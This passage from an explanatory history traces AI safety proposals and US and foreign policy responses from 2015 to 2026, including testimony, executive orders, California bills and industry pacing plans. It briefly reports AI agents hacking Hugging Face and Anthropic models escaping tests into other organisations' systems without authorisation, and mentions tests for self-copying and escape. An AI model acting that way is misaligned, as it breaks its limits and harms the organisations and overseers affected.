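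A second attempt to endorse the principles, in 2023, stalled in the state Senate, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had described the measure as virtually identical to Kiley's resolution, and no group had registered support or opposition.

### Research that officials could use

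In February 2017, a month after Asilomar, researchers met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later, 26 authors published the results, partly funded by the Future of Life Institute. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and a race to the bottom on safety, although it described such a race as a real and urgent threat.

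*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would let attackers carry out existing attacks with less labor, make new attacks possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. One example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim. Fraudsters had to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and a careful one to a single person, but AI could write a careful message to everyone. The paper also described physical dangers, such as swarms of thousands of tiny drones, which no group of people could steer by hand. It predicted that forged videos and targeted propaganda would damage public debate. Face-swapped videos, or "deepfakes", began to spread online while the paper was being written.

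They made four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience, such as computer security. One was "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.
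4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses, security experts and the general public.

The first two came from a worry at the Oxford workshop that officials who did not understand AI might write bad rules, and that researchers who feared bad rules might avoid the subject, leaving officials even less informed. Karnofsky had described a similar cycle in 2016.

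Brundage and colleagues did not request any laws, and they warned officials not to impede research unless the benefits were large enough to justify it. They raised their bolder ideas as questions for further study, such as whether laboratories should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, whether a company could let customers use a powerful system over the internet without giving them the system itself, and whether governments could monitor the hardware that AI needs. OpenAI, where three of them worked, gave customers this kind of online access to GPT-3 in 2020. But it also had a commercial reason to do so, since it could charge for access, so the 2018 proposal may not have been decisive.

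Hurd and Kelly drew on the research for their House report seven months later. The research's narrow scope probably helped, because a legislator could worry about forged videos without having an opinion on superintelligence. Brundage and colleagues mentioned very capable systems only briefly, in their conclusion, so the research's success in Congress doesn't show that legislators had come to share the campaigners' main fear.

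### Three kinds of institute

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of the 26 authors, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. GovAI says it succeeded two earlier research groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale. *AI Governance*, the research agenda Dafoe published that August, started from the expectation that AI would surpass people in strategically important areas within decades (Dafoe, 2018). Dafoe saw this as a reason to train a field of specialists, whereas the White House had given the subject little weight in policy because it doubted such forecasts.

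The centre was small. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from two other funders, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. It described itself as actively advising governments, and listed talks its researchers had given at events involving the US Congress, the House of Lords and the European Commission. Such talks are easy to verify but are weak evidence that anyone acted on the advice. GovAI explained that the centre became an independent non-profit because Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind in 2021 and Oxford would not let him hold both posts.

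Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. By April 2018 it had more than 50 member organisations, including universities and civil liberties groups, and its board had equal numbers from companies and non-profits, Lyons told Congress. It aimed to develop good practices for AI and did not lobby. The Partnership gave campaigners a regular way to talk to the companies, but the companies did not have to follow its recommendations.

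The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, was much larger than Dafoe's centre. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, and Georgetown called it the largest centre in the country for AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had just left the intelligence research agency IARPA.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for funding the centre in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept improving, and thought the details of that action could matter a great deal. It also thought national security officials were too concerned with staying technologically ahead of rivals. Technological superiority does not prevent accidents, and pursuing it can start an arms race. Open Philanthropy hoped that a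 centre presenting its work in national security terms would make those officials more careful. This was a clever choice at a time when legislators discussed AI mostly in relation to China.

Open Philanthropy also listed reservations. It still feared premature regulation and thought the new centre might encourage it. It also thought the centre depended so heavily on Matheny that, if he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave the centre more money anyway. Grants of $8 million that January and $38.9 million in August brought its total to about $102 million.

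By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. When it announced the new funding, CSET reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, OSTP and Congress, and that the White House and the National Security Commission on AI had cited its research. These are good signs of access, although think tanks have an incentive to publicize them. Officials may also cite research only to support something they had already decided to write.

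### Three careers from 2016

The 2016 workshops brought together people who later had a say in AI policy from very different positions. Matheny and Dario Amodei both spoke in Pittsburgh. Terah Lyons helped set up and direct the White House initiative that included the workshops.

Matheny moved between advising the government and working in it. After CSET he oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND, a large think tank that has advised the US government since the Cold War. In 2023 he recommended to the House science committee that advanced AI be licensed. That year Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $15.5 million to spend at his discretion on research into AI and biological risks. He had access to the people who write policy, but he was already running an intelligence research agency in 2016, so that access did not come from the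 funders who later supported him. His career also does not show that any particular decision would have gone differently without him, and Congress had passed no licensing law by the end of 2023.

Lyons moved in the opposite direction, from government to the Partnership on AI, an organisation founded by companies. She became its first executive director and soon testified before Congress. Her White House experience was evidently useful to the Partnership, and her new post gave legislators a reason to hear from her. She invited them to treat the Partnership as a resource but did not ask for rules, and she raised concerns about jobs, bias and privacy as well as safety. Her career is better evidence that officials wanted to hear from an industry-backed body than that fear of superintelligence was spreading.

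Amodei was at Google in 2016 and at OpenAI by 2018, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which he still leads. By 2023 officials had reason to listen to him whatever he believed about safety, because his company built some of the most capable models in the world. His career suggests that building AI can give someone access to policymakers faster than writing about it. It is hard to separate the influence of his arguments from that of his position, and he also had a commercial interest in what officials decided.

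These three stand out because they rose to positions in policymaking. The Pittsburgh programme lists 26 speakers, most of whom continued their careers in research or industry. Two others, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, later joined the National Security Commission on AI from senior positions in computing, so it was possible to enter policymaking without money from people worried about superintelligence.

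### Paying for staff in Congress

The most direct way to gain access was to pay the salaries of people who worked for legislators. A 1970 law allows non-profits to do this in Congress and federal agencies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress already ran such programmes. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a group who became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute's founders had started the programme while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

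Politico published an investigation of the programme, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in October 2023. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies working on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

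The critics' objection was partly about money. Open Philanthropy got most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's AI strategist, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one of its programme officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder had specific policy interests. "That is a conflict of interest," he told Politico. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from and suspected that Horizon was being used to try to hide it.

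Two computer scientists also objected to the policies. Deborah Raji of Berkeley argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the existing leaders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Both feared that this focus would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing.

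Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also supported many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He called the idea that it was acting for financial gain "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico quoted no fellow, but several of their host offices replied. Blumenthal's spokesman said the senator made his own decisions, Martin Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised its fellow, and Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with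 AI.

The claim about selection is open to some doubt. In a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity and did not ask for a particular worldview. People can be interested in these risks without holding any particular belief about them, but a programme advertised this way will probably attract more people who are worried than people who aren't.

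Levine argued that licensing rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare their smaller rivals. He may have been right about start-ups that never build such models, but Raji's concern applies to those that want to catch up, which would need a licence just as they became serious competitors. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it less likely that the network existed to win licences for Anthropic.

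Stretton and Skaggs had the stronger case, because a conflict of interest does not depend on anyone's motives. The arrangement was not secret, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website, but a reader would have had to trace the money through another organisation to find Open Philanthropy. Fuller disclosure would have been easy. Both supporters and critics of the programme recognised a harder problem, which was that Congress lacked its own technical staff. Zwetsloot hoped that government offices would one day have enough permanent experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. Brundage and Bryson had called for government to hire such experts in 2016. It had not done so, and private donors could therefore choose which experts to pay for.

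Civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, began to organise a rival network and briefed congressional staff in September 2023. Raji thought they could not compete with the better-funded safety advocates. But that money had bought access to officials, not public support. By 2026 the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, according to a campaign group cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute was by then paying people to make videos about the danger.

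## Which early proposals came back in US policy after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government on what they were building, much as Sam Altman had suggested in 2015. Five of Altman's ideas from that year were specific enough for a government to adopt: observing developers, requiring safeguards during development, having outsiders review the work, creating a new agency, and funding research. All five came back after ChatGPT, though more often in proposals and voluntary promises than in law.

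The table traces the early proposals through six later measures. The first is Altman's testimony to the Senate, and the last is the outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic.

| Measure | Observing developers | Safeguards during development | Outside review | New agency | Money for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Licences or registration | Tests before release | Independent audits | Yes | Unspecified incentives to comply |
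| Company commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary sharing of information | Tests and better security | Outside testers | No | The companies' own research |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Compulsory reports | None required, but companies report on their tests and security | Not required | No | A pilot scheme for researchers |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Safety plans and incident reports | A safety plan and a means of shutdown before training | Yearly audits | A board in an existing agency | A public computing cluster |
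| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Published plans and incident reports | Developers follow their own plans | Not required | No | Planning for a public cluster |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Risk assessments when training starts | A wait before a model helps to build the next one | Compulsory tests, and evaluators inside companies | Not necessarily | Not among the five principles |

Of the six, only the executive order and SB 53 ever bound a developer.

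Similarity alone doesn't show that a measure came from the 2015 campaign. Governments have tested drugs and inspected aircraft for generations, and anyone worried about a dangerous new product might think of doing the same. A link is more convincing if the same person worked on both proposals, or if someone cited the earlier one.

### A letter that asked for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly.

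The institute's letter of January 2015 had asked only for research, so sceptics could sign it. The new letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, imposed by governments if necessary. Elon Musk and Stuart Russell signed both. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis signed only the first, and LeCun said publicly that he disagreed with the premise of the second. Altman didn't sign the new letter either, and complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

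The signatories also asked for permanent measures: regulators devoted to AI, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Much of this resembles Altman's 2015 plan, though the letter did not cite it. The letter cited the institute's own Asilomar principles and a recent statement by OpenAI that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and the signatories said that point had come.

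No leading laboratory paused, and Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Like the 2015 letter, it was easier for the heads of laboratories to sign because it did not call for them to stop anything.

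### Altman asks for licences

Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted both the company and outsiders to test models before release, and he wanted incentives for companies that complied.

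Altman went further when Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. He proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, according to a transcript on Hygo News. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

Sam Altman's call for AI regulation is the clearest case of an early proposal coming back, because he made it in both 2015 and 2023. In 2023 he added licensing, but he left the threshold as vague as the "checkpoint" in his 2015 proposal. He also now wanted outsiders to test what a model could do, rather than review parts of its code as he had suggested in 2015. OpenAI had already asked one outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to examine whether GPT-4 could act on its own.

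Altman no longer wanted developers to keep advanced systems on computers with no network connection, a safeguard he had once supported. He now argued that gradual release to the public made AI safer, because developers learned from how people used it. The argument has some merit, since no laboratory can foresee every misuse, but releasing AI to the public was also OpenAI's business.

Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Congress did not create one. The two senators who had led the hearing, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, tried again in 2025 with a new bill. Their bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the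 Department of Energy for testing before release or pay heavy daily fines.

The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but only Congress could put it into effect. Matthew Scherer had included the same check in his 2016 design for a hypothetical regulator. This may well be a coincidence, as legislators have an obvious reason to control how far an agency's power extends.

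### Promises, and then an order

The White House moved faster than Congress by asking companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to internal and external testing of their models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. Most of the commitments covered only future models more powerful than those already on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

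Biden made part of this compulsory on 30 October. Under Executive Order 14110, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need anyone's permission. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Probably no existing model had reached the main threshold. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

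The reports resemble Altman's first proposal of 2015. The threshold gave officials a quantity they could measure, which his checkpoint had lacked. The idea for the threshold did not come from Altman, who in 2015 had used computing power only to guess when superhuman machines might arrive.

The order has some personal links to the early campaign. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser who helped write the order, had worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, which Jason Matheny led and Open Philanthropy also funded, had helped with the drafting. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, had read Altman's posts before Altman published them. These links are good evidence that the campaign's later institutions had influence, but poor evidence that anyone drafting the order had Altman's posts in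 mind. A simpler explanation for the order's content is that the companies had promised to do many of the same things three months earlier.

The Commerce Department then set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards laboratory. The institute could not require companies to submit their models for testing, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test theirs before release.

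### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was closer to Altman's 2015 plan than anything Washington adopted. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year that the developer was complying. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer's carelessness led to a catastrophe.

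An earlier version of the bill would have created a state office for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. After Anthropic and others objected, legislators replaced the office with a small board.

OpenAI's 2015 founders disagreed about the bill, which Musk supported. OpenAI, under Altman, opposed it and argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. This matched Altman's 2015 request for a national regulator, but no such federal law was expected. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

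Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The second objection is close to the Obama administration's approach of regulating AI by its uses.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Large developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Wiener had dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement from his earlier bill.

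SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which had the same author, and out of a report that Newsom commissioned from academics after vetoing the earlier bill. Its connection to the early campaign is looser and rests mainly on the staff analysis of SB 1047, which mentions the Asilomar principles.

A law that lets companies write their own plans depends on them to take the task seriously. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic had written one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy. He concluded that a company could submit one document for the law and use another "for real". If even Anthropic, which had supported the bill, kept two documents, a less willing company could comply with very little effort.

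### Washington turns against regulation

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this with a signature because the order rested on Biden's reading of an old law. The compulsory reports ended before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule for them. The new administration described Biden's policies as barriers to innovation (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026).

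Altman's position moved in the same direction. When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier.

Republicans in Congress also tried to block state regulation of AI for ten years, through a provision in Trump's 2025 tax bill. Only one state had passed an AI-related law by 2016, but states had passed over 131 by 2024, according to Migineishvili and colleagues. Companies complained that they could not follow dozens of different sets of rules. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because there was no federal law to replace the state ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wanted a national standard that would make developers disclose how they tested their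 models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

An early proposal against regulating AI also came back. Adam Thierer, who urged "permissionless innovation" on the White House in 2016, had argued since 2024 for a moratorium on AI regulation to give the country time to learn about the technology first. In December 2025 Trump pursued the same goal without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

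### The companies ask again

By the summer of 2026 the leading companies again wanted federal rules, though not the same ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the framework OpenAI published in June set out the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the scheme needed.

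Anthropic followed eight days later with a stricter plan. Until then it had mostly backed disclosure laws, including SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that it was time for binding rules and compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they fly. Under the plan, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed compulsory tests.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic expected the computing threshold to become outdated as dangerous models got cheaper to train, and wanted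 eventually to replace it with capability tests. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would leave state laws in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

Incidents that summer made the argument less theoretical. AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported four cases in which its models had reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Altman's forgotten 2015 proposal to keep advanced systems off networks during development was meant to prevent accidents of this kind.

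Legislators responded with bills, several of which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes:

- The Frontier Act, from members of both parties, would have the Commerce Department license independent assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of advanced systems keep a way of shutting them down, as SB 1047 would have done.
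- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on building superintelligence.

On 28 July, employees of the AI companies published their own letter, which had 1,134 signatures by September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Asking for the means to slow down was a smaller request than the immediate pause the Future of Life Institute had demanded in 2023, but it came from people developing the technology.

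Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also answered the usual objection that slowing American companies would let China win. They argued that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. This argument is plausible while China is behind, but it gets weaker as the gap closes.

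### September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. He was worried about AI that helps build its successors and about the Hugging Face attack. He thought an extra year or two could help a lot if developers used it well. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments to help set the pace and the United States to seek an agreement with China.

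Altman agreed the same day and promised the same access for evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and added, "I've been sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Altman and Musk, who had planned their letter to the government eleven years earlier, now both publicly supported a slowdown as the heads of rival companies.

Trump rejected the call the next day. At his golf resort in Ireland, he acknowledged that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He wanted to keep the American lead over China. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

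David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, made nearly the opposite accusation. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He argued that their two companies were the frontier, so they needed neither a law nor an antitrust exemption. If they refused to slow down without the regulation they preferred, he said, people would know they were making "another bid for regulatory capture". Trump thought strong regulation would ruin the companies, while Sacks thought they would benefit from it, so both could be right only if they had different rules in mind.

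Sacks had been making this charge for about a year. In August he called Amodei's plans a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China caught up, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). But in May 2025 he had also said that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, though he objected that people were exaggerating it without evidence.

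His challenge to the companies was fair, because a company that believes its next model is dangerous can delay it today. But Google, Meta and xAI were also building frontier models, and might have overtaken any company that slowed down alone.

Some Democrats thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and introduce criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said legislation could not be rushed, and the House was about to leave for the election campaign.

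On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed an accord on safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no legal force. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the voluntary promises of 2023, did not sign, though Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump had cancelled Biden's order, and his accord was much like the 2023 promises that preceded that order. He also told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as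 their term for all AI.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November. They would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
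2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
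5. Regulators would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

The fourth principle has a clear forerunner in Altman's 2015 proposal that a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. Amodei wants a delay so that people stay involved when AI builds AI. A direct influence is likely but unproven. Altman thanked Amodei "especially" for reading his drafts, so Amodei knew the earlier proposal and may have contributed to it. But Amodei did not say he was reviving Altman's plan, and he dated his own work on the risks to 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Fear of machines that improve themselves is also much older than either proposal, since I. J. Good described the possibility in the 1960s.

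The fifth principle still has the same gap as Altman's checkpoint, because Amodei proposed no values for the levels and left them to an agency with the right expertise. This is defensible, since a number chosen in 2026 could soon be out of date, but the law's effect would depend almost entirely on the levels the agency chose.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the waiting period for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed for everyone, possibly because Anthropic feared losing ground to competitors. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

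Amodei asked for more regulation on two disputed points than a company seeking protection normally would. He wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wanted people to be able to sue a company even if it had obeyed the law.

Mowshowitz agreed with him about both but doubted that the first three principles would have much effect. The major laboratories already test their models, and a careless company could write a reassuring risk report. Anthropic and OpenAI had also given evaluators slightly less access than they had promised, partly because they were protecting trade secrets. Casar thought the approach inadequate and again called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

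By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the development of frontier models. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. To enact any bill, they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

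## How did governments outside the United States respond?

In October 2015 Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark briefed UN delegates in New York on the dangers of AI. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 the EU enacted binding duties for the companies that build them. The early campaigners or their organisations had some part in all three events. But for much of the time in between, governments abroad were responding to other things, including liability for robots, economic growth and an AI program's defeat of a champion at the board game Go.

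### A briefing at the United Nations

Georgia's UN mission and UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, held the New York meeting on 7 October, mostly to discuss national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) reported 130 participants from more than 65 countries. Tegmark wrote in *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015) that his talk starts almost two hours into the recording and Bostrom's 20 minutes later.

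Gizmodo reported that the delegates heard about superintelligence, but UNICRI, in its own account, stressed a danger closer to its usual work, that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver such weapons. UNICRI said it already had a new programme on AI and robotics, so the briefing can't have started it. The programme grew into a Centre on AI and Robotics, which UNICRI (2016) hoped would give policymakers better knowledge and lead to "balanced" policies. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) reported that UNICRI was still opening the centre in The Hague in June 2019.

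Safety advocates had more direct access here than in most national capitals, but they got little from it. The centre could study and advise but had no authority over any government or company.

### Japan's eight principles

On 29 April 2016, Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu with eight principles for developing AI. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the principles included human control of AI networks and respect for dignity and privacy.

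The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* had described the Japanese government as wanting international rules with which developers "will have to comply". Takaichi's proposal was weaker. According to Tsuchiya (2018), she asked the G7 to lead discussions that would take into account a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework, and the other countries agreed to continue discussions on that basis. They did not adopt the eight principles.

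The main causes of this proposal were probably domestic. Takaichi's ministry had been studying the effects of more intelligent networks since February 2015. The American example can't explain the proposal, because the White House did not announce its AI workshops until four days after Takaichi spoke. Bostrom's institute had informally advised Japan's foreign ministry, but there is no sign that its advice reached her ministry.

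A panel of experts expanded the proposal into the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines* (2017). Under its principle of controllability, developers should test systems in a closed environment first and consider whether people could shut them down or cut them off from the network. Altman had wanted something similar in 2015, but as a legal requirement.

### Two committees in Westminster

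The UK House of Commons science committee published its report on robotics and AI on 12 October 2016, the same day as the main White House report. The MPs thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to begin at once. They proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. On safety, they focused on checking that systems work as intended and proposed nothing specific for superintelligence. The government did not set up the commission, but in 2017 it announced a smaller Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

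A House of Lords committee considered the same issues in April 2018. It discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were more mundane, though still pressing. The peers thought a general AI law inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on existing regulators. They also proposed five principles for a national code. The fifth was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. Taken literally, this would rule out many autonomous weapons and even harmless deception, such as a computer bluffing at poker.

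Britain had two of the world's leading institutes on existential risk, at Oxford and Cambridge, but Parliament treated the subject as marginal. Both committees were more interested in whether Britain had enough skilled people and how the health service and other public bodies should use data. These were domestic concerns, and Britain had preferred to rely on existing regulators for as long as the United States had.

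### Should a robot be a legal person?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. The resolution was not binding, but it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose laws on the subject. It also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, and included a code of conduct for robotics engineers.

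In the first draft, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux warned, much as Bostrom had, that AI might surpass human intellect in a way that threatened people's control over their own creation, and even the survival of the species. In the final text, members kept only the statement that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term.

Most of the public argument was about the Parliament's request that the Commission study whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they cause. The request addressed cases in which it may be hard to hold anyone liable. If a care robot that has kept learning since its sale injures a patient, the manufacturer may be able to show that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner that nobody misused it. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and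 a compensation fund for such cases.

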